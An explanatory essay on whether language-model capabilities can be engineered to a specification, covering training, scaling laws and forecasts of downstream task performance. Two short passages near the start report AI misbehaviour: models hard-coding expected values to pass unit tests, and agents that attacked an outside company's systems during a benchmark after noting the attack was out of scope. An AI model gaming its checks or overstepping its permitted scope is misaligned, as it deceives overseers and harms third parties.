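# Whether AI capabilities can be reliably engineered toward specified targets

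## What would it mean to engineer an AI capability to a specification?

Engineering an AI capability to a specification means stating, before training a model, which tasks it will be able to do, how well and at what cost, and then building a model that meets that specification. Engineers in older fields do this routinely. A bridge designer, for example, specifies the load a bridge must carry and shows by calculation, before construction begins, that the design will carry it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, know how to make models better, but people in the field disagree about how well anyone can predict what a new model will be able to do and how much of that a developer can choose.

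### How developers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very long mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. These are random before training, so the output is noise.

The first stage is pretraining. A training program feeds the network text from an enormous collection, and at each token the network assigns probabilities to what might come next. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how each weight should move to make the true next token a little more probable, and the program nudges all the weights that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The measure of success is the loss, the model's average error in prediction:

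$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that always assigned the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 at one quarter. Developers measure the loss on text that they kept out of training, because otherwise a model could score well by memorising. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the whole training process takes. Loss falls as compute increases, along a regular curve called a scaling law.

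Scale alone can considerably change what a model can do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares three early OpenAI models with nearly identical designs. The original GPT could label simple texts but could not generally write coherent ones, GPT-2 wrote reasonably well, and GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much compute as training the original GPT.

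A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given an instruction, it may well carry on writing the instruction. Later training stages, together called post-training, turn it into a model that answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to match good human-written demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, one in the language of an encyclopedia and one about people who built a special rocket.

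Human preference is a weak signal for hard problems. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, pointed out in Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that people are poor judges of which answer is better and tend to favour longer ones. So developers added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, such as doing a sum or writing a program that must pass tests. An automatic grader accepts or rejects the result, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that one good example is enough to fine-tune on, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ enough in quality for the grader to tell them apart.

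To learn a specified ability, a model has to succeed at it sometimes, Douglas explained, because a problem it always fails yields no reward to learn from. Pretraining supplies the occasional early success. The check also has to measure the right thing, and Douglas conceded that models find ways around even unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), for instance by writing the expected values directly into the code.

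Finally, developers test the model, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which depends on how the tester words the prompt. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* shows two prompts for the same arithmetic problem. Each begins with a solved example, which gives only the answer in one prompt and includes the steps in the other. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says step-by-step prompting can make a model much better at mathematics with no further training.

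Capability here means what a model can do on a class of tasks when it has been prompted well and given suitable tools, as distinct from its behaviour, which is what it tends to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had a benchmark to solve instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went ahead. The attack showed what the agents were capable of, but mounting it on a task that did not call for it was a matter of behaviour. A developer might change that behaviour without changing the capability.

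### What developers write and what training produces

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the pocket calculator as an example of engineered capability, because somebody built in each of the calculator's methods for doing arithmetic. If it gets a cosine wrong, an engineer can find the faulty routine and replace it.

Developers of a language model write much less than this. They choose the architecture (the layout of the network), assemble the data, and set the training objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down). They also write the grading programs for post-training. To use CSET's examples, nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that "bring" takes an object, although trained models have both. Training produces the weights, which contain the model's abilities but appear in the file as billions of random-looking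 numbers.

A developer who wants a particular ability has to work indirectly, by changing the data, the objective or the amount of compute and then observing the result. This does not by itself rule out engineering, since metallurgists can deliver steel of a stated strength without placing individual atoms. Whether AI capabilities can be engineered in the same way depends on how reliably the things a developer controls determine the resulting abilities.

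### A specification with all its parts

Suppose a developer promises a customer a model that repairs security flaws in software. The example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A full specification would contain these parts:

- Task class: given the code of an open-source program in the language C and a report of a security flaw in it, write a patch that closes the flaw and leaves the program's other functions working.
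- Pass rate: 90% at the first attempt, on 500 flaws that play no part in training.
- Cost: at most $20 million to train the model and $3 to produce a patch.
- Date: 1 March 2028.
- Excluded ability: the model must not be able to write working attacks on the same kind of flaw. Skilled testers, with the best prompts and tools they can devise, must get one for fewer than 1% of the 500.

The last item limits what the model is able to do, so refusing to write attacks is not enough to satisfy it, though it would satisfy a rule about behaviour. If a tester can talk the model out of refusing, the model had the ability all along and breaks the specification. This item is also the hardest to verify. A test can show that an ability is present, but as CSET notes, it can rarely show that one is absent, because the next tester may find a prompt that the last one missed.

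### Four tests

People who call AI progress predictable, or controllable, may mean any of four things, and the claims run from modest to very demanding:

1. Average progress: the developer can forecast how good the model will be overall, as measured by its loss or by an average over many tasks.
2. A given ability: the developer can forecast how well the model will do on one named class of tasks.
3. A chosen ability: the developer can pick a class of tasks and produce a model that does them at the required level.
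4. Nothing unwanted: the developer can do that without also producing abilities that the specification rules out.

Suppose the developer of the patching model trains ten small models, fits a curve to their losses and predicts that the full-sized model will reach a loss of 1.70. It reaches 1.71. The forecast of average progress is excellent, but it doesn't predict how well the model writes patches. When the developer tests the model on the 500 flaws, the pass rate is 38%, and nobody in the company had known whether to expect 10% or 80%.

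A team can predict a score accurately without being able to control it. Suppose this team had also correctly forecast the patching score of 40%. It would have passed the test of predicting a given ability, but it would still have had nothing to deliver, because the customer asked for 90%.

So the developer sets out to produce the ability. Engineers collect 20,000 old flaws and write an automatic check for each: does the program still run as it should, and does the known attack now fail? After some months of reinforcement learning the model repairs 92% of the held-back flaws, in time and within the budget. The chosen ability is there. (A developer might also get this far with no forecast at all, by training until the score passed 90% and stopping. What rules that out here is the date and the cost. A promise to deliver by March for $20 million is a forecast, whatever else it is.)

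The testers then ask the model for attacks, and it produces working ones for 55% of the flaws, so it fails the last requirement of the specification after meeting all the others. To fix a flaw, the model had to work out how hostile input reaches it, which is a large part of what an attacker needs to know.

Evidence for one of these claims is often used to support another, and several authors have tried to separate at least the first two. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) noted that developers could predictably improve general performance by scaling up, but could hardly predict how well a model would do on a specific task. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called this combination a source of risk, since it makes progress easy and its dangers hard to anticipate. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*,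 Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argued that an experiment could refute the claim that loss falls with compute along a particular kind of curve, but not the claim that new abilities will appear as loss falls, unless its proponents say in advance which abilities and when. That criticism is fair when applied to the loose version of the claim about new abilities. It also shows what a specification adds, which is a named ability, a required level and a deadline, so that the claim can be proved wrong.

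### Grown, or built to order?

Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios in September 2026 that AI developers are much less able to design a model's specific behaviours than traditional software developers are. "Instead, you're sort of growing it," he said. CSET describes a new model's specific capabilities as "discovered, not designed".

The history gives this view solid support. GPT-3's best-known ability was few-shot learning, which means picking up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. Bowman recounts that its developers seem to have found out only after training that this worked on practical tasks. The discovery that GPT-3 reasoned better when asked to write out its steps came several months after its wide public release. Bowman concluded that a laboratory paying for a larger model was buying "a mystery box", because it could be confident of getting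 valuable new abilities but could not say which. However, he was writing in 2023 about abilities that arose as by-products of text prediction. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard major stage of training only in 2025, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025).

The opposing view rests largely on that newer stage. It holds that developers can now produce a chosen ability by taking a capable pretrained model, finding a goal that a machine can check, and applying compute. Douglas said in 2025 that the field finally had an algorithm that could deliver expert-level reliability "given the right feedback loop", though he thought the conclusive demonstrations so far were in competitive programming and mathematics. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, went further and predicted that AI will solve every task that is solvable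 and easy to verify. Karpathy argued similarly in November 2025 that developers specify an objective and search for a network that does well against it, and that where a task is verifiable, they can train a network to do it extremely well. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* contrasts hand-written software, which automates what people can specify, with trained networks, which automate what people can verify. It also warns that verification may turn out to be harder than training.

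Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the broadest statement of this position to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said that only about seven things matter, including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, and that clever methods count for little. He reported that reinforcement learning now improves with training as steadily as pretraining did, across a wide variety of tasks. He was very confident about tasks that can be verified and had a little doubt about those that cannot, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. This is interview testimony from someone whose company sells the product, not a measurement. Consistent with the four tests, he also admitted that the general advance had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he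 was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

The two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. Mallen and CSET mostly discuss what a developer can know or dictate in advance, while Douglas and Wei mostly discuss what a developer can achieve by aiming for it. Krakauer and colleagues count a system as engineered if people designed or trained it to produce a target behaviour. By that definition, a patching model trained on 20,000 flaws is engineered for patching, even if people understand little about its weights. Its skill at writing attacks is not engineered, because nobody designed or trained the model for that purpose.

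They do conflict over generalisation, the spread of a skill beyond the tasks in training. Patel asked Amodei why companies build separate training exercises for individual office programs if models generalise so well. Amodei answered that Anthropic does not try to teach every skill individually, but trains on many tasks so that the model will generalise, as happened in pretraining. He gave an example from the time of GPT-2, when someone gave the model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the pattern, doing a rough statistical regression that it had never seen in that form. This is grounds for confidence, as Amodei intended, but it also shows a model gaining an ability that nobody had specified. In the patching example, generalisation lets the model apply what it learned from practice flaws to the customer's flaws, and it can let the model apply the same skill to attacks.

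## How accurately can the result of a training run be forecast?

The developer of the invented patching model used ten small models to predict a loss of 1.70 and got 1.71. Real developers make forecasts like this with a simple formula, and some have been very close. But developers have also built several very expensive models at the wrong size by relying on the same formula.

### The scaling law for loss

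The most widely used version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters each, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

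The term $E$ is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. Text is partly unpredictable (a sentence that begins "She was born in" can continue in thousands of ways), so no model can achieve a lower loss. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for limited size, because a network with $N$ parameters falls short of the perfect predictor however well it is trained. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for limited training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes a finite number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ as 0.34 and $\beta$ as 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the training penalty by 18%.

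A developer with a fixed budget has to trade one penalty against the other. Each parameter costs about six arithmetic operations per token: a multiplication and an addition when the network makes its prediction, and twice as much again when backpropagation works out the correction. Training compute is therefore $C \approx 6ND$, and a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

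$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

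Putting these back into the formula leaves a law in compute alone, where $K$ is another constant:

$$L_{opt}(C) = E + K\,C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

With the published constants the exponent is about −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

### A worked example, and a correction

The remaining published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$ and $B = 410.7$. Consider two models that cost roughly the same to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

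- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test this. It was a demanding test because Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest fixed budget in their experiments. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. But two runs at that scale could only confirm that models should be smaller and train for longer, and couldn't establish the best size.

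The published constants are a poor guide to the best size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded $\beta$ down from 0.2849, which inflates the training penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors when it should have summed them. One of the original lead authors confirmed this.

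The table applies each set of constants to Chinchilla's budget of $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

| Constants | Predicted loss of Chinchilla | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.94 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.92 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

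The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the recommended sizes differ by more than a factor of two, because the loss barely changes near its lowest point. With the published constants, shrinking Chinchilla from 70 billion parameters to the supposed optimum of 32 billion would lower its loss only from 1.937 to 1.930. The formula therefore forecasts the loss of a sensible design much more reliably than it identifies the best design.

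The refit agrees with the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla, about 20 tokens per parameter, which two other methods in their paper supported. But it doesn't support their stated precision of 0.001 for the exponent that links model size to compute, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a different method of reading the graph and got an interval more than forty times as wide, around the same central value of 0.50. For runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

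*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. Even if this optimum were known perfectly, it would not account for the cost of running the model. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more tokens per parameter, because it is cheaper to run.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI applied the one-variable form of the law to GPT-4. A run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company built training methods meant to behave the same way at every scale, then checked whether they did. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts.

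For the loss, the team fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here $c$ is the floor and $b$ is negative. The team made the forecast shortly after the big run began and used none of its partial results. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own internal code, which they had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss landed on the curve. The report shows this in a graph without stating a percentage error. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

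The other forecast concerned an ability, writing short Python functions, as measured by a benchmark called HumanEval. This time the team extrapolated from models with at most one thousandth of the compute, using

$$-\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log \text{pass rate}(C)\right] = g\,C^{-k}$$

where $g$ and $k$ are positive constants and the left-hand side is an average over a set of problems $P$. The logarithm gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model passes one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, the ordinary average is 26%, but the logarithmic average corresponds to 10%. A good forecast of this quantity is thus not quite a forecast of the score that people quote.

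The logarithm also makes the hardest problems unusable, because when a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is too low to measure. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models had done on them. Before training finished, the team registered predictions that used only information available before it started. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest bucket and nearly as good for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The law describes a bucket as a whole, because a larger model sometimes does worse on an individual problem.

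This was a serious test, and the predictions were mostly accurate. However, it left out the 15 problems that small models could not solve, which are where a new ability would show up.

OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which it could not foresee GPT-4's performance. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but accuracy rose sharply.

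OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on one body of code and its pass rates on most of one programming benchmark. The GPT-4 Technical Report contains no such forecast for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Of the four tests, OpenAI passed the one for forecasting average progress and partly passed the one for forecasting a single given ability.

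### Why two scaling laws gave opposite advice

OpenAI's forecast depended on small runs that resembled the large one. An earlier episode shows that such forecasts can fail when the small runs differ from the large one in ways nobody has noticed.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that strongly influenced the design of GPT-3 and its successors. As Hoffmann and colleagues summarise it, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the model would be about 166 times larger under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times larger under Hoffmann's. Developers who followed Kaplan's rule built Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG, and trained each on 300 billion tokens or fewer.

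Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, whatever its length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation along with several others. They reproduced Kaplan's method, changed one thing at a time, and after each change measured the exponent $a$ in $N_{opt} \propto C^{a}$. A value of 0.5 means that size and data should grow together. These are their results on a large collection of web text:

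| Change to the method | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| None: Kaplan's method reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Drop that last change, and tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88. The 5.5-fold advice reflects a figure of 0.73, which his team reached after a correction for batch size, the amount of text the model processes per update.)

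The learning-rate schedule mattered little. The larger errors all affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer, for example, understates the computation by roughly 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, when the learning rate climbs from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, and many small models would have reached their best stopping point before it ended. Errors like these lift one end of the line more than the other, which changes the slope that a developer extrapolates.

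Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results can come from the same underlying law. They simulated 20 models that obeyed Hoffmann's formula exactly, the smallest with 790 parameters, and counted parameters as Kaplan had, without the embedding (the table that converts tokens into numbers). The fitted exponent was close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's law described small models fairly well but was inaccurate when developers applied it to large ones.

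### Can small experiments be trusted?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models can be useful for forecasting, but that researchers have not tuned them enough. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and batch size.

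With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one, and with 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It predicted the larger models accurately only with 256 combinations. This is because small models are much more sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher tries only a few combinations, the small models look worse than they are, and the curve fitted through them is wrong.

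This makes small experiments more demanding but still feasible, because a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The result also fits with the work of Porian and colleagues, in which tuning the optimiser at each model size finally brought the exponent to 0.50.

Long extrapolations are risky even with tuning. Lourie and colleagues drew independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because their estimates of the floor $E$ differed. Small models' losses are still far above the floor, so they are little help in estimating it, yet the floor makes up most of the predicted loss at very large scale.

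Assumptions about the floor can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. One applies a rescaling step called normalisation before each block of computation, and the other applies it after. Normalising before the block did better at every size in the range they explored. When they let each version have its own floor, the curves implied that normalising after the block would win at some larger size, but when they assumed a shared floor, normalising before it stayed ahead. The small runs cannot settle which assumption is right.

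### From a small error in loss to a large error in cost

The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. Hoffmann's version adds the two penalties together, so the benefit of extra data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this directly and found that it does depend on it: increasing both together helps more than the sum of the separate gains. They added one exponent to the formula to allow for this,

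$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

and tested both versions on research models larger than any used in the fit. On one collection of runs, Hoffmann's formula missed by 2.5% on average and the new one by 2.3%, which is hardly an improvement. On the other, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

In the worked example, the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla was about 3%, so an error of 5%, or even 2.5%, matters here, though it would be excellent in most kinds of forecasting. Errors were largest where model size and data were badly out of proportion, which helps explain how OpenAI could extrapolate so much further. Developers usually keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed as they scale up, so they need to predict only a single line.

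Small errors in predicted loss become very large errors in the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to each of four published sets of training runs in roughly the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. For the same target loss, the most pessimistic curve required 14 times as much compute as the most optimistic one in the best case, and 146 times as much in the worst.

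Part of that spread came from poor fitting, since the usual procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting would not remove the problem. On artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit still disagreed by a factor of about 75, because the curve is so flat. With Hoffmann's published constants, 14 times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by only about 0.08, so an error of 0.08 in the forecast loss amounts to a 14-fold error in the compute.

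A specification that includes a price requires the second kind of forecast. If the developer of the patching model had extrapolated that far, and the required compute were uncertain by a factor of 14, a run budgeted at $20 million could cost $280 million. Training larger test models would narrow the range, but the developer would have to pay for them from the same $20 million.

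## Does a forecast of the loss say which tasks a model will be able to do?

The developer of the patching model predicted the loss almost exactly but still did not know whether the model would repair 10% of the flaws or 80%. The usual remedy is to predict the loss from the compute, then predict the task score from the loss, using a curve fitted to smaller models already tested on the task. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that Meta did something similar for its Llama 3 models. Meta's team forecast how much probability the model would give to a benchmark's correct answers, then converted that probability into a score.

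### Two steps, two chances to be wrong

The curve in the second step is usually S-shaped. On questions with four options, a weak model guesses and gets about 25%, a strong model levels off near the top, and the score climbs in between. Here is an invented curve of this kind, where $L$ is the loss and $S$ is the share of questions the model gets right:

$$S(L) = 0.25 + \frac{0.70}{1+e^{20(L-1.90)}}$$

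The score reaches 60%, halfway through its rise, when the loss is 1.90. The table compares an exact forecast of the loss with one that is off by 0.02.

| Forecast loss | Score if the true loss is 0.02 higher | Score if the forecast is exact | Score if the true loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 25.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| 1.90 | 53.1% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| 1.70 | 93.1% | 93.7% | 94.2% |

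On the flat parts of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the forecast loss hardly matters, but in the middle it shifts the predicted score by 7 points. That error is only about 1% of the loss, so the forecast would be a good one. With an error of 2.5%, like the one Videau and colleagues measured for Hoffmann's formula, a developer who expected 60% could get 45% or 75%.

The developer also has to know at what loss the score climbs. Suppose none of the small models has a loss below 2.20. The curve above predicts scores of at most 25.2% for them. A second curve, with its climb centred on a loss of 1.80, predicts 25.0%, and no test of 500 questions could detect the difference. Yet at a loss of 1.85, the first curve predicts 76% and the second predicts 44%.

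### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Real tasks may not follow such tidy curves at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a paper that came before the one on small experiments, went back to results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. They checked how many tasks fitted the formula

$$S = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants for each task. If a task obeys this formula, its score plotted against $e^{cL}$ is a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models. Eighteen tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. The other 28 fell into five groups:

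- Inverse: the score gets worse as the models improve.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way.
- Noisy: the score improves, but individual models scatter widely around the trend.
- Trendless: the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs along an S-shaped curve.

The 39% figure depends on using a straight line as the standard. A breakthrough task counts as irregular even if an S-shaped curve fits it perfectly, though a forecaster who had seen only the flat part of the curve could not predict the rise. The tasks include widely used tests such as BoolQ and HellaSwag. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and accept that better methods of measurement may overcome the difficulty.

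Their other finding is a harder problem for forecasters. Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to measure the loss on some common text, and the choice of text can reverse the conclusion. One group of models was trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and another on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When the loss was measured on C4, both groups lay on the same curve for HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly, which has nothing to do with continuing a passage of English. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better by one measure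 of loss and the C4 models by the other.

Details of the test matter too. Magnusson and colleagues included ten of the same tasks in a second project. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which had more answer options per question, among other differences. BoolQ showed a trend in the first project but not in the second, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. For another task, SIQA, an early version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

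### Why the wrong answers matter

Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers score multiple-choice tests, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the right answer of a four-option question. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts 0.5 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 in both cases.

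The testing software takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the text of each option and rescales these so that they add up to one:

$$q_{\text{right}} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

On a multiple-choice test, a model gets the point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. A forecast of $p_{\text{right}}$ therefore isn't enough to predict the score, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives 0.02 to the right option and 0.01 to each of the others, so it gets the point. A larger model gives 0.10 to the right option and 0.15 to a wrong one, so it loses the point even though its probability for the right option is five times as high. These numbers are invented, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options do tend to rise together as compute grows.

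They tested this on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of $p_{\text{right}}$. After the rescaling, only about 40% did, and the all-or-nothing score lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the correlations.

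These correlations are for single questions, but developers mostly forecast averages over hundreds of questions, where random errors tend to cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these errors do not fully cancel, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only when one of them is close to winning. If so, an average could remain irregular, but it doesn't follow that averages usually do. They also noted that Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks.

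### Forecasts that came close

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, left the loss out altogether and fitted the score directly to the compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the score corrected for guessing, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. For example, if $Q$ is 61% and $\alpha$ is 0.2, ten times the compute raises $Q$ to 73%.

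Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted their direct law to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average. The largest miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The direct law had a mean relative error of 2%, compared with more than 6% for each of two versions of the two-step method. The researchers attributed the two-step method's larger errors to compounding, which the invented table above illustrates. A close fit to the smaller models did not ensure an accurate forecast. On ARC Challenge, one two-step curve fitted those models better than one of the direct formulas did but gave a worse forecast.

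However, the test conditions were favourable. Every model trained on the same mixture of data, with 20 tokens per parameter, and the team excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. When they trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. So a law like this can extrapolate an improvement that has already begun, but it cannot be used to predict when a model will first score above chance.

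Much of what people want from a language model is not multiple choice. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied problems for which the model has to write its own solution. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted

$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E + \frac{K}{C^{\alpha}}$$

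to the results on GSM8K, where $E$ is a floor, as in the law for loss, and $K$ is another constant. Forecasts for the largest model became reliable only when the fit included runs with at least about a hundredth of its compute.

A second law in the same study replaced compute with the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. Its constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models with about one hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute, but its predictions were only about as accurate as the compute law's. To use it before training a model, a developer would also have to forecast that probability, so the forecast would again take two steps.

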